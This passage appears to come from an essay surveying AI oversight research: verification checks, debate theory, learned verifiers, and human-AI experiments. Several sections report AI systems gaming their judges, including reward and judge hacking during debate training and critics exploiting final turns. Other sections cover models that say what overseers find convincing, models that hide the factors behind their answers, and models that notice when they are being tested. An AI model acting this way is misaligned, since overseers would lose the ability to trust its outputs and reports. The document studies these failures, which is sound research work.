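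Some large calculations can be tested in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 restaurants each order different amounts of 1,000 ingredients, and an AI produces a table of what each order would cost from each of 1,000 suppliers. Recalculating the table directly takes a billion multiplications. The overseer can instead flip a coin for each supplier. For each ingredient, the overseer adds up the prices from the suppliers whose coins landed heads. Calculating the cost of every order at these combined prices takes a million multiplications. The overseer then checks whether each order's cost matches the sum of the AI's entries for that order from the same suppliers.

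If any entry is wrong, this test, called Freivalds' check, finds a mismatch at least half the time. Whatever the other coin flips turn out to be, including a supplier with a wrong entry changes the gap between the two totals by the size of the error, so the totals can't match both with that supplier and without it. Twenty repetitions take 20 million multiplications instead of a billion, and miss an error less than one time in a million.

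### Mistakes in carrying out the checks

The classical theory assumes a verifier that never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who sometimes does. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly. The person does the check correctly and exposes a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

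1 − c(1 − q).

A slip can also make a true claim fail. If the AI always supplies what the check requires, a true claim passes n checks in a row with probability at least cⁿ. Suppose the overseer rejects a claim at the first failed check and wants to accept at most one in a million false claims. The table shows the results for a test like the one with the socks, where q = 1/2.

| Checks carried out correctly | Rounds needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
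|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 100% |
| 99% | 21 | 81% |
| 90% | 24 | 8% |

A person who gets one check in ten wrong needs only four extra rounds to keep out false claims, but may reject almost every true one. An overseer who tolerated some failures would do much better. When 90% of the overseer's checks are correct, a true claim passes at least 90% of them and a false one at most 55%, on average. With 100 checks and a pass mark of 75, both kinds of error fall below 1 in 10,000.

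Zhang and colleagues keep the strict rule but let the overseer stop early and choose questions as the conversation develops. The overseer acts like a gambler who starts with $1, multiplies it by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)) after each passed check, and loses everything after a failed one. The overseer accepts the claim if the money reaches $20. If the claim is false, the bets are never favourable on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however the AI adapts its answers.

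The value of q has to come from the structure of the task. In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements drawn at random from a complete list, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 99% chance of missing it. Reducing the risk of accepting this schedule to 5% would take 299 random checks, so it would be better to check all 100 requirements once. Freivalds' check needs far fewer draws because at least half of all possible draws expose even a single wrong entry.

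Splitting up a review can still help if a person would lose track of a long check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to verify a matrix product, the kind of calculation in the restaurant example, that take the same total effort. They assume that a person multiplies the matrices directly without a mistake 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a false result. Five rounds of Freivalds' check reduce this to 3.3%, and a true result still passes at least 91% of the time. The advantage depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, its risk of false acceptance would fall to about 3.4%.

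The theory takes c as given. Anyone applying it has to show that people carry out the checks as reliably as c requires, even when an AI words its answers to confuse them.

### Debate

Some claims are hard to support with a single piece of evidence. An AI can prove that a seating plan exists for a difficult group of guests by producing one, but it may have no short proof that no such plan exists. A second AI can try to refute a claim that no plan exists by producing one. If the second AI is good at finding plans but fails to find one, that is evidence that the first AI is right.

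Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. Several turns can help the judge, as in chess. If an AI claims that White can force checkmate within ten moves, it plays White and its opponent plays Black. A judge who knows only the rules of chess can see whether White succeeds. White has a winning strategy exactly when the claim is true, but a false claim can survive if Black plays badly.

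In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle much harder problems than it could alone. If both sides argue perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the size of the problem, a judge limited to quick calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Some of these problems seem to need an extremely long time to solve directly.

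### Learning from a judge's verdicts

A winning argument can exist without the debaters knowing how to find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study how they could learn. The learners here are the debaters, not the overseer. The judge has a fixed way of ruling that the debaters don't know, though they do know a class of possible judges that includes the real one. Each round has four steps:

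1. A question arrives.
2. One debater, the Proposer, answers yes or no.
3. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, take turns to present a fixed number of arguments.
4. The debaters see the judge's verdict.

A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is false. The debaters never see the true answers, so nobody tells them which of their answers were mistakes.

The basic model assumes a reliable judge, meaning that the Proposer always has a strategy that wins with the true answer whatever the Responder says, and never has such a strategy for the false answer. Even a reliable judge can rule for the wrong side if the Proposer argues badly for a true answer or the Responder is careless in challenging a false one.

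Earlier theories of debate have each debater minimise the number of rounds in which the verdict goes against it. In the worst case, the Proposer defends a true answer perfectly in every round. Every possible Responder then loses every round, so all are equally good by this standard and the Responder has no goal to work towards.

Lechner and colleagues propose minimising regret instead, which excludes losses a debater could not have avoided. They call a round irrefutable if the Proposer gives the true answer with arguments that no reply can defeat. The Responder's regret is its number of losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. The Proposer could have won every round with the right arguments, so its regret equals its number of losses.

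The two regrets together limit the number of mistakes. Let T be the number of rounds, U the number of irrefutable ones, and L_P and L_R the losses of the Proposer and the Responder. One of them loses each round, so L_P + L_R = T. No mistake can happen in an irrefutable round, so

mistakes ≤ T − U = L_P + (L_R − U),

which is the Proposer's regret plus the Responder's.

### A debate with two arguments

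A small example from the paper shows how much the choice of objective matters. Every round has the same yes-or-no question, and the Proposer can use argument A or B. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the true answer however the Responder replies. After the other argument, the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder supports. The debaters know these rules, but not which answer is true or which argument is decisive.

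Suppose the true answer is yes and the decisive argument is A. The verdicts are then as follows.

| Proposer's answer and argument | Verdict if the Responder agrees | Verdict if the Responder objects |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with A | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, with B | Yes | No |
| No, with A | Yes | Yes |
| No, with B | No | Yes |

The Proposer picks one of the four combinations at random and keeps using it until it loses. It then switches to another combination, chosen at random from those it hasn't tried. No other strategy has a lower expected loss in the worst case.

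Now suppose the Responder always agrees, which counts as optimal if only its worst-case losses matter. If the Proposer starts with "yes", it wins every round and makes no mistakes. If it starts with "no, with B", it also wins every round, but every answer is false. If it starts with "no, with A", it makes one mistake, loses, and has a 1 in 3 chance of switching to "no, with B" and staying there. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is

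¼ × T + ¼ × (1 + (T − 1)/3) = T/3 + 1/6.

On average, the Proposer gives about 333 false answers in 1,000 rounds but loses only a quarter of a round. Lechner and colleagues state the weaker bound of T/4, which counts only the runs that begin with "no, with B".

A Responder that minimises regret always objects. The Proposer then loses with every combination except "yes, with A", so it switches until it reaches that one. Each of the other three has an even chance of coming before "yes, with A" in the random order, so the Proposer loses 1.5 rounds on average. Only two of those three contain a false answer, so it makes one mistake on average, within the paper's limit of 1.5. The objections sometimes defeat a true answer, as with "yes, with B", but they also lead the Proposer to the argument that no objection can defeat.

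### Debaters that cooperate

Even debaters that minimise regret can fail. In another example from Lechner and colleagues, the judge always answers one special question correctly, whatever the arguments. The true answer to every other question is no, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will persuade the judge, and the right guess follows no pattern.

Two debaters that work together to avoid mistakes make at most one, because they can answer no to every ordinary question and learn the answer to the special one from a single verdict. A Proposer that tries to win may lose half its rounds on the ordinary questions whatever it does. Its worst-case regret is therefore T/2 even if it learns nothing from the verdicts on the special question and guesses the answer every time. If the special question comes up in all T rounds, this Proposer makes T/2 mistakes on average.

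Lechner and colleagues take this as a case where opponents cannot learn and cooperators can, but the example shows only that minimising worst-case regret doesn't prevent competing debaters from failing. Competition doesn't force them to fail, because a Proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question makes at most one mistake there and has the same worst-case regret of T/2. Cooperation is also difficult in practice, since a developer can't directly reward debaters for avoiding mistakes that nobody observes.

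For cooperating debaters, the debate learning dimension gives the exact number of mistakes that the best deterministic method makes in the worst case, just as the Littlestone dimension does for a learner that sees the truth. Both definitions use a tree of questions, but the debate tree has a branch for every combination of answer and arguments that the debaters could choose. An imaginary opponent decides the verdict on each branch and the question that follows. The verdicts along any path must fit at least one judge in the class.

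Because the debaters never see the truth, their number of mistakes depends on which of the remaining judges is the real one. For a path q and a set of true answers h that the verdicts on the path still allow, let m(h, q) be the number of false answers the debaters gave along it. The depth of a tree is

min over q of (max over h of m(h, q)),

and the dimension is the greatest depth of any tree. If the depth has no limit, no deterministic method has a mistake bound.

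For example, suppose one question has four possible arguments. Either the true answer is no and the judge always rules no, or it is yes and one unknown argument makes the judge rule yes whenever either debater uses it. The debaters can try arguments 1 and 2 in the first round and 3 and 4 in the second, answering yes once and no once. They then know the truth and have made exactly one mistake, whichever answer is true. No deterministic method can guarantee fewer, so the dimension is 1. With 4d arguments, debaters using the same method need 2d rounds and make d mistakes.

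### When the judge rules wrongly

Lechner and colleagues also allow the verdict to differ from a reliable judge's in up to k rounds. In the last example, if the true answer is yes, k wrong verdicts can hide the decisive argument the first k times the debaters use it. To be sure that none of the 4d arguments works, the debaters have to try each one k + 1 times, which takes 2d(k + 1) rounds at two arguments per round. Both answers remain possible until the last of these rounds, so a deterministic learner can turn out to have answered wrongly in at least half of them, or d(k + 1) rounds.

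With d = 10 and k = 100, that is 1,010 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels and k of them are wrong, the best methods make at most about k + √(kL) + L mistakes for Littlestone dimension L, up to constant factors on the last two terms. With L = 10 and k = 100, that is 100 plus terms on the order of 32 and 10. Debate does worse because each wrong verdict makes the debaters repeat the whole search, when a single correct verdict would have settled the question.

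If those 100 wrong verdicts occurred in 10,000 rounds, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time and the debaters about 10% of the time. Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes can be on the order of kd even if the debaters choose at random. They also prove that a method that runs 4k copies of the best learner can keep the number to that order. The Proposer gives the answer that most copies choose, and one copy chosen at random picks the arguments and learns from the verdict.

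At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. The others make at most d mistakes each in the rounds when they are chosen, so at most 4kd in total. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have never received a wrong verdict. The chosen copy is therefore one of these copies with probability at least 1/4. So the expected number of mistakes by the majority is at most four times 4kd, or 16kd.

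Enough wrong verdicts can make learning impossible. In another example, the true answer is the same for every question, and the judge rules correctly on three quarters of the possible exchanges. If the debaters choose their arguments at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes in total on average, however many questions they answer. But if a third of all verdicts are wrong whatever the debaters argue, the share of correct verdicts falls to ⅔ × ¾ = ½. The verdicts then carry no information about the truth, and the debaters are wrong half the time.

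These examples are worst cases, and real errors may do less damage. Each wrong verdict also counts separately in these results, so if all judges share a false belief, as physicists once did about the aether, k grows with every question the belief affects.

### Verifiers learned from examples

An overseer with too many arguments to read could train a program to check them. Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025), a verifier reads such a chain and decides whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps.

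The simplest goal is a verifier that is accurate on average. Suppose one of 1,024 candidate verifiers is always right, and an expert has marked the first faulty step in each solution in a random sample. With about 1,000 marked solutions, the Occam bound gives 95% confidence that any candidate agreeing with the expert on all of them has an error rate of at most 1%.

This guarantee fails if an AI keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Suppose the verifier accepts all correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, and the AI solves one kind of hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 100 correct solutions and about 999 wrong ones. About 91% of the solutions it accepts are therefore wrong, even though it misjudges only 1% of the attempts. The real share could be higher, because an AI that revises its work after each rejection soon produces solutions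 unlike those in the sample.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, trustable verification. On most problems, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, including kinds it has never seen. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and an expert supplies them all, the Occam bound also gives the number of sample problems needed for this goal, because every departure from the expert's solutions counts as an error. If a problem has a single ten-step solution and 50 possible steps at each point, the solution provides 10 × 49 = 490 examples of a wrong step. However, the verifier rejects any valid solution that the expert didn't include.

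Learning can be far slower when problems have many correct solutions and the expert gives only one, chosen at random. A correct solution can eliminate only the candidates that would reject it, so if each candidate rejects a different small set of solutions, an example eliminates at most one candidate. With a million candidates, the learner may need on the order of a million examples, compared with about 1,700 under the Occam bound. The method that learns from that many examples accepts a solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. An overseer using this method would trust an answer only when every remaining trust rule agreed.

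All these guarantees still require the problems themselves to come from the same source as the sample. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) allows problems and solutions to arrive in any order, and an expert corrects the verifier after each one. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a faulty step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one. Soundness mistakes are often more serious because the AI builds on the faulty step, whereas after a rejection it can try again.

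Preventing all soundness mistakes can require a verifier to reject many correct solutions. If exactly one of 1,024 possible solutions is wrong, a verifier that must never accept it may have to reject the 1,023 correct ones first, while a verifier allowed one soundness mistake makes only that mistake. This is the same reason an overseer needed up to 1,023 checks to find one bad topic among 1,024 without a mistake.

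For other problems, perfect soundness is much easier to achieve. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which a farmer must take several items across a river but can't leave certain items together. A verifier that doesn't know the rules can start by accepting only the moves it knows are legal, then add a move each time the expert overrules a rejection. With 20 unknown moves there are about a million possible sets of rules, but the verifier makes at most 20 mistakes and never accepts an illegal move.

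A good verifier can also make a weak AI much more capable. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the AI has a 50% chance of getting each step right. It writes a complete correct proof only about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the AI tries again after a rejection, it needs about 40 single-step attempts on average. With an imperfect learned verifier, the system sometimes gives up or produces a wrong proof. Balcan and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong proof in terms of the verifier's soundness mistakes, which are the wrong steps it accepts, and this probability is zero if the verifier makes none.

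A verifier's training examples have to include what happens after its own mistakes. Balcan and colleagues construct an AI that often proposes a particular wrong step after someone rejects a correct one. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so examples collected from one almost never include this wrong step. A verifier trained on those examples may reject a correct step, then see the wrong one for the first time and accept it. Training the verifier on corrections to its own decisions can reduce the rate of soundness mistakes by a factor of about d, the VC dimension of the class of verifiers. An overseer should therefore be wary of a checked history that someone else collected, because the AI may respond differently to the overseer's own mistakes.

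### Two AIs and a referee

Competing AIs can also help an overseer decide which of two models to trust. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a researcher with two programs that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction means making the proteins and examining them under an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to run as few experiments as possible. Two provers offer to help, and at least one is honest.

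The simplest version of the method starts with a random sample of proteins. Both provers report what the two programs predict for each protein and what experiments would show. If the reports agree, they are correct, because one prover is honest. If they differ, the researcher checks only one point of disagreement, however large the sample. The check shows which prover gave the false value, and the researcher uses the other prover's reports for everything else.

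A random sample is not enough if both programs are very accurate. If one is wrong about 1 protein in a million and the other is wrong about 3, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no errors by either. The researcher needs a sample of the proteins on which the programs disagree, and these may be too rare to find by chance. Canetti and colleagues devised a way for the provers to supply this sample and for the researcher to detect any cheating.

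When the researcher draws inputs uniformly and counts errors, then with high probability the chosen program's error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better program's, for any ε above zero. For more general measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε. With only one prover, the researcher would have to check almost every possible protein to achieve comparable accuracy. However, the provers may have to do work that grows exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can avoid this.

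The method can't help an overseer choose between an honest answerer and a human simulator with the same checked record, because the two disagree only on questions nobody can check. The overseer therefore can't make the single check that would expose a lying prover. If both provers lie in the same way, the overseer sees no disagreement. Canetti and colleagues note that such methods often seem to work even when neither prover is committed to honesty, as long as the two have opposing goals.

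### Which questions admit such evidence

Evidence of this kind is most useful for answers that take a lot of work to check, such as the claim that a large program has no security flaw. If an AI proves in a formal language that the program can never reveal a password, for example, a computer can check every step of the proof. People then only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. They can still get this wrong, and Zhang and colleagues mention the same risk for mathematical proofs that an AI translates into formal language.

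An argument can also let an overseer check an answer they couldn't have judged unaided. A long proof may be too difficult for the overseer even though each step is easy to verify. The guarantees hold only if the claim is definitely true or false and a false claim has a known chance of failing each check. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims without a definite truth value from their model, and they don't count a request for clarification as evidence, because a false claim need not fail it.

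Facts about the world are harder to support with arguments or proofs. Lechner and colleagues argue that AI systems will probably surpass people more through facts they have learned than through raw calculation. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Predicting the shape of any possible protein seems too hard for even a fast computer, so they think AlphaFold succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. It has no short proof that a prediction is right, so a sceptic has to check it by experiment.

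An AI's account of its own reasoning is also weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which language models left out factors that had influenced their answers, so a plausible explanation doesn't establish how the AI reached a conclusion or whether it was being honest. An overseer can still check what the explanation implies about the subject without knowing how the AI works.

Many arguments combine steps people can check with steps they can't. Suppose an AI recommends a dose of a drug for newborns and cites ten studies of adults and animals. The overseer can confirm that all ten exist and that the AI reports them accurately. But the recommendation also assumes that newborns will respond as those studies suggest, which nobody can ethically test. An honest answerer would include that step only if it thought the step was sound, while a human simulator would include it if the overseer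 would find it convincing.

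## Experiments with people and language models

Arguments and evidence help an overseer only if they make the overseer more likely to believe right answers than wrong ones. Researchers can test this by giving people questions that they can't answer but the researchers can. They use a similar design to test whether a model that learned from easy questions also gets hard ones right. Both kinds of experiment use questions that are hard to check but have known answers as substitutes for questions that nobody can check.

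### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. They hired ten people, five for each of two tasks, and let them chat with a language model that often made mistakes. One task used multiple-choice exam questions on specialised subjects. In the other, people had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, which was too little time to read it, but the model had the full text. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

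| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

These results leave out one person from each task who scored far higher than the others without help. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving these people out makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

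People with the model were more accurate than either alone, but they were overconfident. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they built up a checked history of the model's answers. They learned to trust the model about facts but not about arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. An overseer gets no such feedback on questions that can't be checked. The feedback may not have mattered much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the work to the second.

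In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest a simpler explanation for the gain on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. In the transcripts, people who got an exam question right sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People who sent no messages did best. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may have talked longer about harder questions.

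A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right with probability a whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they answer a share k + (1 − k)a of the questions correctly, which is k(1 − a) more than the model alone.

People scored 57.2% on the exam questions without help. If they guessed among the four options whenever they didn't know, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% without a special prompting method. The formula then gives 76%, almost exactly what people achieved with the model. People and models probably find some of the same questions easy, which would lower the strategy's real score, but the calculation shows that people could have reached their score with the model without ever catching it in a mistake.

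The strategy adds less as models improve. If the person still knows 43% of the answers and the model is right 95% of the time, the gain falls from 18 percentage points to 2. If the questions are so hard that the person knows none of the answers, the gain is zero, because the person then believes everything the model says and is right as often as the model is.

The story questions are better evidence that people can check an AI's claims. Participants couldn't know the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the length of the conversation. Some participants asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. This worked because they had the text, even though they didn't have time to read all of it.

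### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and few participants could do much better than chance without help. Participants knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it did significantly worse, at 69%. People who also read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

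In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then did about 20 minutes of online research and made a final estimate. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated for checking its answer.

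GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have done slightly better and saved about 16 hours of research.

The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it. The research questions GPT-4 suggested were little help in finding contradictions. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

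Some increase in confidence is reasonable after a search that finds no contradiction, but its size should depend on how often the search would catch a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes a wrong answer with probability d but never contradicts a right one. If the research finds nothing, the probability that the answer is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25(1 − d)).

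This is about 97% if d is 90%, but only 79% if d is 20%. People who treat a weak search as a strong one will be too confident, and non-experts may not know which kind they have done.

Recchia and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the simple forms of help they tested. Experts might have found more of the errors, and a full debate might have helped more than a list of suggestions.

### An AI fact-checker that is sometimes wrong

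In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people who checked facts with an AI's help. They took 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models and treated labels from especially careful human raters as correct. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the usable runs gave the most common verdict.

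The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This rule bases trust on the AI's own confidence. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on these sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones. An overseer could not choose a threshold this way for questions whose answers can't be checked, or find out whether the AI's confidence was related to its accuracy on them.

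The researchers also tested nine methods of showing the AI's work to raters, with about 72 people in each group. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 difficult sentences with two of these methods and without help.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
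| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly worse than with no help |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow them, whether the AI was right or wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion. Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when Jain and colleagues decided the difficult sentences by a majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence. Another group saw two AI reports written to support opposite verdicts. These reports neither raised nor lowered accuracy, possibly because raters ignored them.

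The benefit of evidence disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and showing them evidence made no significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer could train a model only on questions that people can judge and hope that it also answers hard ones correctly, instead of trying to improve people's judgement on hard questions. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. For example, the easy questions might be school science and the hard ones university science. The researchers had the answers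 to both, but withheld the hard ones when training the models on easy questions.

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weak model in place of the human overseer. The weak model labels the training examples, including some it gets wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

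(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score).

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that scores 70% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. In one of the main results, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

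So a model can learn to do better than its teacher. But researchers can calculate the recovered share only if they have correct answers that the teacher lacks. For questions nobody can answer, they would have to assume the model improves on people in the same way. It could instead learn to copy people's mistakes, as a human simulator would.

### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Unsupervised elicitation is meant to remove the need for a teacher. It searches the model for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. Many versions use the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), so they rely on more than the checked history.

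One well-known method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It then looks for a simple formula, called a probe, that turns the model's activations into probabilities. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1, and one should be close to 0. A probe that detects truth meets both conditions. But if the text also mentions what a character called Alice thinks the answer is, a probe that gives probability 1 to Alice's answer and 0 to the other meets them equally well.

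*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this kind of consistency. Its experiments suggest that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it relates to truth.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods, including easy-to-hard ones. They gave each method unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of an easy one, or both. The easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then scored the results against answers they had withheld.

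In the first test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. The researchers added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent to the model.

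The methods did worse on real political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth. An overseer who had checked such a method only on maths problems without the added character would have had no warning of this.

The second test used computer scripts, some of them malicious. A developer looking for rare attacks would have mostly safe examples, so the researchers made 99% or 100% of the training scripts safe. They measured how often a method rated a random safe script as safer than a random malicious one; guessing would score 50%. No method that learned from the scripts scored above 75%. The easy-to-hard probe, which had learned only from comparisons of numbers, scored 87% with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on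 a very simple task can therefore transfer to a different one, but how well it transfers can depend on the model.

The third test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no agreed truth value. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. Every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, even when it ranked the maths solutions well. An overseer therefore could not have used a method's confidence to tell which questions had answers the model could know.

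Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and combining labelled easy examples with unlabelled hard ones. Both approaches helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are much weaker than today's best, and did not include methods that retrain the whole model.

The scores may also overstate how well the unsupervised probes work. Such a probe can divide statements into two groups without showing which group is true. The researchers labeled as true whichever group gave the better score, which requires knowing the answers. An overseer without any answers could separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still take the false ones to be true.

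### Training models to convince a judge

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a model with rewards from another language model that acts as a judge. The first model may then learn to get high scores from the judge instead of answering correctly, which researchers call judge hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe experiments with maths problems whose known answers could be used to measure accuracy. When the judge evaluated solutions directly, the rewards it gave rose throughout training, but true accuracy peaked and then fell. An overseer who saw only the rewards would have thought the model was still improving.

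The researchers then added a second AI, Bob, to criticise the solutions of the first, Alice. Accuracy rose higher than with the judge alone and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy with correct answers as the training signal. If those two figures were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach about 69%. The comparison favours the judge-only method, because an overseer without the answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

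Bob also learned to hack the judge by writing in capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers limited the length of his criticism because accuracy collapsed in early experiments without a limit, but a short limit might prevent him from explaining a subtle but real mistake. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest, since a developer would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer.

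A research update on LessWrong in July 2026 also reported that accuracy rose while the models learned to exploit the judge. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model debated competition maths problems before an 8-billion-parameter judge. Training with debate raised the accuracy of the proposed solutions more than training with rewards from the judge alone, but less than training with rewards based on the correct answers. In one version, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The researchers called the results preliminary because they had run each method only once and had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the comparison prompts.

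A model's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because training depends on which answers earn more reward. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Correct solutions earn twice as much reward on average, so the model learns to produce them. But an overseer who followed the judge's verdicts would discard 80% of the correct solutions. A debate can therefore be useful for training even if its verdicts are a poor guide to individual answers.

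*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success in making a judge more accurate by training models to debate, after earlier work had found no significant gain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer. In their tests on code, logic and maths, debate helped only when the weak judge was above a certain level of ability.

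How well an oversight method seems to work depends on what it is compared with. In many experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. Most AI systems in use are right far more often, so believing them is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than human judges who saw the answer a leading model had chosen for itself.

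### Behaviour during tests

The models in these experiments might have behaved differently if nobody had been testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

These figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed. A model might recognise a test and act as it always does, or it might change its behaviour without any sign that it noticed. Researchers could compare its behaviour in tests it does and doesn't recognise, but the tests it recognises may be more artificial, and that alone could affect the results.

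Tests written by AI may contain clues that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that prepares a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py", which the model under test could read. Language models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle signs, so removing the obvious clues may not be enough. Random audits of everyday answers avoid this problem, but only for checkable questions.

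### Shared errors in automated research

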